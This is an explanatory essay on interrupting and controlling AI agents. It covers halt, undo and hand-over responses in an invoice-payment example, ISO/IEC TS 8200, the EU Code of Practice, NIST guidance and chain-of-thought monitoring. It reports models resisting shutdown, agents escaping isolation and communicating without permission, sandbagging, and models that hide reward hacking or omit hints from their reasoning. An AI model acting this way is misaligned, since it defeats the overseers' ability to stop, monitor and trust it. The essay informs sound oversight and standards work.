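Suppose the agent has 400 invoices to pay. For each one, it instructs the bank to pay, records the payment in the company's ledger, moves the invoice to a folder for paid invoices and emails the supplier. A monitor raises an alarm just after the agent has instructed the bank to make payment 230.

The simplest response is to halt the agent by cutting its access to the bank and the files. No more money leaves the account, but the ledger still lists invoice 230 as unpaid, so a clerk who takes over the list may pay it again. If the connection closed before the bank confirmed the order, nobody at the company knows whether the payment went through. Another 170 suppliers are still unpaid.

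The company could try to undo the work instead. Programmers can group related database operations into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. The ledger entry and the record of where the file is stored could form one transaction, but the bank and the supplier's inbox are outside the database, so it cannot cancel a payment or an email. The company can ask for its money back, but the supplier may refuse. Undoing can also destroy good work, because restoring the old copy of a moved file erases any correction a colleague has made since.

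A person can weigh these problems, but must first find out what the agent has done. A driver who takes over under UN Regulation 157 can look at the road, while an accountant woken at 3 a.m. has to start from a list of bank transfers. Checking all 230 payments at two minutes each takes nearly eight hours, unless a reliable log shows that only payment 230 needs checking.

| Response | What it leaves | What the company needs beforehand | Main weakness |
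|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 229 invoices finished, one in doubt, 170 untouched | A switch that the agent cannot disable | Someone may pay invoice 230 twice |
| Undo | Ledger and files as they were | Transactions or backups, and ordinary software to restore them | Cannot recall money or emails |
| Hand over | The same as halting, with a person in charge | A reliable log and someone who can read it | Slow, and the person may miss a mistake |

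The company can make all three responses work better by preparing for them. It can give each payment a reference number that the bank uses to reject duplicates. It can also hold every order for an hour before sending it to the bank. If the agent pays ten invoices a minute and the alarm sounds at payment 230, only 23 minutes have passed, so the company can still cancel every payment. Holding orders delays every payment by an hour, and it helps only if the monitor detects the problem within that hour.

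A committee could turn this into a testable requirement, such as this one with invented figures: "After a stop command at any step, the system shall send no further payment orders and shall list, within ten seconds, every order that the bank has not confirmed. It shall do both in each of 1,000 runs with a simulated bank." As with the robot arm, an assessor can run this test without understanding the model.

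The stop command has to work even if the agent acts against it. An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions, because they reduce its reward. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods do not have this problem and that engineers can modify others to remove it. But their proofs do not cover today's language models, which learn in several different ways. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, but the model prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

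### Controllability under TS 8200

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the work and one that can intervene. The AI must show its state to a controller outside it, which may be a person or another program, and carry out the controller's instructions. ISO/IEC note that such control can be important for AI that cannot be fully explained.

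TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. The halted payment run is therefore unsafe until someone finds out what happened to payment 230, which is sensible. But on a literal reading, the run remains unsafe even then, because 170 unpaid suppliers are also an unwanted consequence. TR 5469 is easier to apply here because it calls only for tolerable risk.

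ISO/IEC recommend that developers define states that last long enough to test and that qualified people can observe, for example in logs. "Waiting for approval" and "ordering a payment" are suitable states, but "planning to pay the wrong supplier" is not, because no log entry outside the model shows it. TS 8200 is therefore more useful for building and testing the switch than for deciding when to use it.

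A separate ISO/IEC series, 42119, covers AI testing and builds on existing software testing standards. Its subjects include red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and the quality of systems that generate text. A common method would let two laboratories compare results, but someone would still have to set the pass mark. Red teaming also doesn't give a failure rate, because the reasoning used for the robot arm's 200 trials works only for independent, typical runs, and red teamers choose their attacks deliberately.

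### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers providers a way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers can choose another way to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it gives providers less protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

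Providers that sign the chapter always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes people losing the ability to shut a model down reliably. For each risk, the provider defines measurable levels of capability and decides which are acceptable, with a safety margin. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The provider sets its own threshold, as under ISO/IEC 24029, but has to justify it to the EU's AI Office.

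The Code requires evaluators to try to draw out the model's full abilities and to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. Under the Code, 20 working days is enough to evaluate most risks. Qualified outside evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the provider looked early for outside evaluators and found none who were qualified. The report to the AI Office has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of what the model did as well as its scores.

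The chapter covers models, not the systems that customers build with them. Model providers have to consider foreseeable uses, but the chapter places no duties on the company in the payment example. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and limiting who can use a model. None of them covers stopping an agent partway through a task. The AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk uses, but paying invoices is not normally one of them.

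### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026 NIST launched a programme to support industry standards for agents, open protocols and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). An agent without its own identity is harder to interrupt. If it pays invoices through a clerk's account, for example, the company cannot block it without locking out the clerk, and the bank cannot tell from its log which of them ordered a payment. NIST continued this work in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

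NIST's most detailed advice on containing agents is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that use them. Under these practices, organisations should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" its activity. They should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and test the controls before relying on them. The document gives no figure for "rapidly", so an assessor can measure how long a shutdown takes but has no limit to compare it with.

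NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks the operator's limits. They give unauthorised payments as an example. If an agent skips the required approval and pays a supplier to finish the job sooner, that is a control incident. If it pays because of a hidden command in an invoice, they treat the action as instructed by an attacker. The distinction helps investigators look for the cause, but the company needs the same off switch in both cases.

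The controls themselves also need testing. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped the isolation meant to contain them. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents had also been communicating with one another without permission. A document describing the agents as isolated would not have revealed either problem.

NIST is also preparing a common vocabulary for attacks on agents and defences against them. Comments on the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), close on 18 December. The vocabulary is meant to inform later standards, which could specify the attacks an agent has to withstand.

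### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents. For example, one might read invoices, another check the bank details and another make the payments. If each agent leaves it to the others to check that an invoice is genuine, the company can end up paying a false one. To make responsibility clear, the company could name one agent as safety lead, or have a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team.

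A committee could easily require either measure, but an assessor would still have to check whether it works. The assessor can read the team's configuration to see whether it names a lead, then put a false bank account in an invoice to see whether the team stops the payment. The invoice test gives better evidence than the configuration, because a lead that approves everything also meets the written requirement.

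### What an assessor can test

The documents on agents and general-purpose models mix things an assessor can try out with things the assessor can only read about.

| Subject | What an assessor can test | What an assessor can only read |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption, in TS 8200 | Whether a stop command works at every step, and how quickly | Why the developer considers a state safe |
| Limits on access, from NIST, NSA and CISA | Whether the agent can reach a blocked account or website | The plan for responding to an incident |
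| Dangerous abilities, in the Code of Practice | Whether the model can, for example, break into a test network | Why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable |
| Serious incidents, in the Code of Practice | Whether the report arrived on time, for instance within five days for a serious security breach | The provider's account of the root cause |

Most tests that can give a clear pass concern the ordinary software around the model. Tests of the model itself work better as warnings. A model that breaks into a test network has that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt or better tools.

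### The proposal to keep reasoning readable

The nearest current equivalent to IEC 61508's advice against AI concerns the reasoning that many language models now write out before they answer or act, called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers measure how well this text reveals a model's intentions and take care to preserve that visibility. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta contributed to the paper.

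They have a technical reason to expect the text to be informative. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they write. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only as written text, which the model reads before it produces the next piece. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text. This does not guarantee that people can understand the text or that it includes the reasoning they most need to see. On easier tasks a model may not need to write anything down, so readers depend on its tendency to do so anyway.

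Models that cheat in training sometimes write "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of certain cheats in programming tasks, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions. But when they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

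Developers could also lose readable reasoning in other ways. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from ordinary English. New designs could also let a model reason at length in internal numbers rather than in words.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish measurements of how readable a model's reasoning is and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release the model. If the reasoning becomes less informative during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer that chooses a design without readable reasoning might explain that choice in the model's public documentation. Similarly, IEC 61508 allows a method graded NR (not recommended) if the developer gives reasons, but the developer has to agree those reasons with an assessor. The proposal does not provide for an assessor.

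### When the reasoning leaves out the reason

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what changes their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit hints that earned them reward for wrong answers. The models exploited the hints on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

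These rates are a serious warning against using the reasoning as an explanation. They are less informative about monitoring for dangerous plans, because a model can follow a hint without long calculation. Earlier work, recounted in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), found that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring. It also found that developers can train models to make their reasoning more informative. Whether the improvement survives further training or deliberate evasion is unknown.

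The property is also difficult to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes using a language model to score legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A model that picks answer A because of the professor's note and then writes a clear, complete argument for A could score well on both measures, even though TS 6254 would class the argument as a justification and not the rationale.

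### Should a standard require it?

Korbak and colleagues themselves warn against firm commitments to protect a model's reasoning in its present form, because these could prohibit some methods of training the reasoning directly that might make the model much safer. They give the example of a developer that accepts slightly less informative reasoning in return for a large improvement in behaviour.

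A required score would also give developers a reason to train models to write text that scores well, and Baker's experiment shows how that can go wrong. Requiring developers to show users the reasoning could have a similar effect, because companies would want the reasoning to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on that point. A rule also could not cover every danger, since an agent can send a payment to the wrong account without much reasoning.

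These objections are stronger against a pass mark than against a duty to measure and report. A committee could require developers to repeat Chen's test with hints chosen by an outside assessor, and to publish how often the reasoning mentions them. To estimate a rate of about 25 per cent to within three percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, the assessor would need about 800 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Buyers and regulators could then see whether each new version of a model gave a less accurate account of how it reached its answers, though the result would not show that the model is safe.

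No standard or code appears to require developers to preserve readable reasoning. The EU Code of Practice comes closest. Providers must give outside evaluators access to a model's chains of thought "if available", and the European Commission lists a loss of legibility as an example of what they should report to the AI Office. Its examples of safety measures include removing training data that might make the reasoning unfaithful. But a provider whose next model reasons entirely in internal numbers could still comply, because it would have no chains of thought to share.
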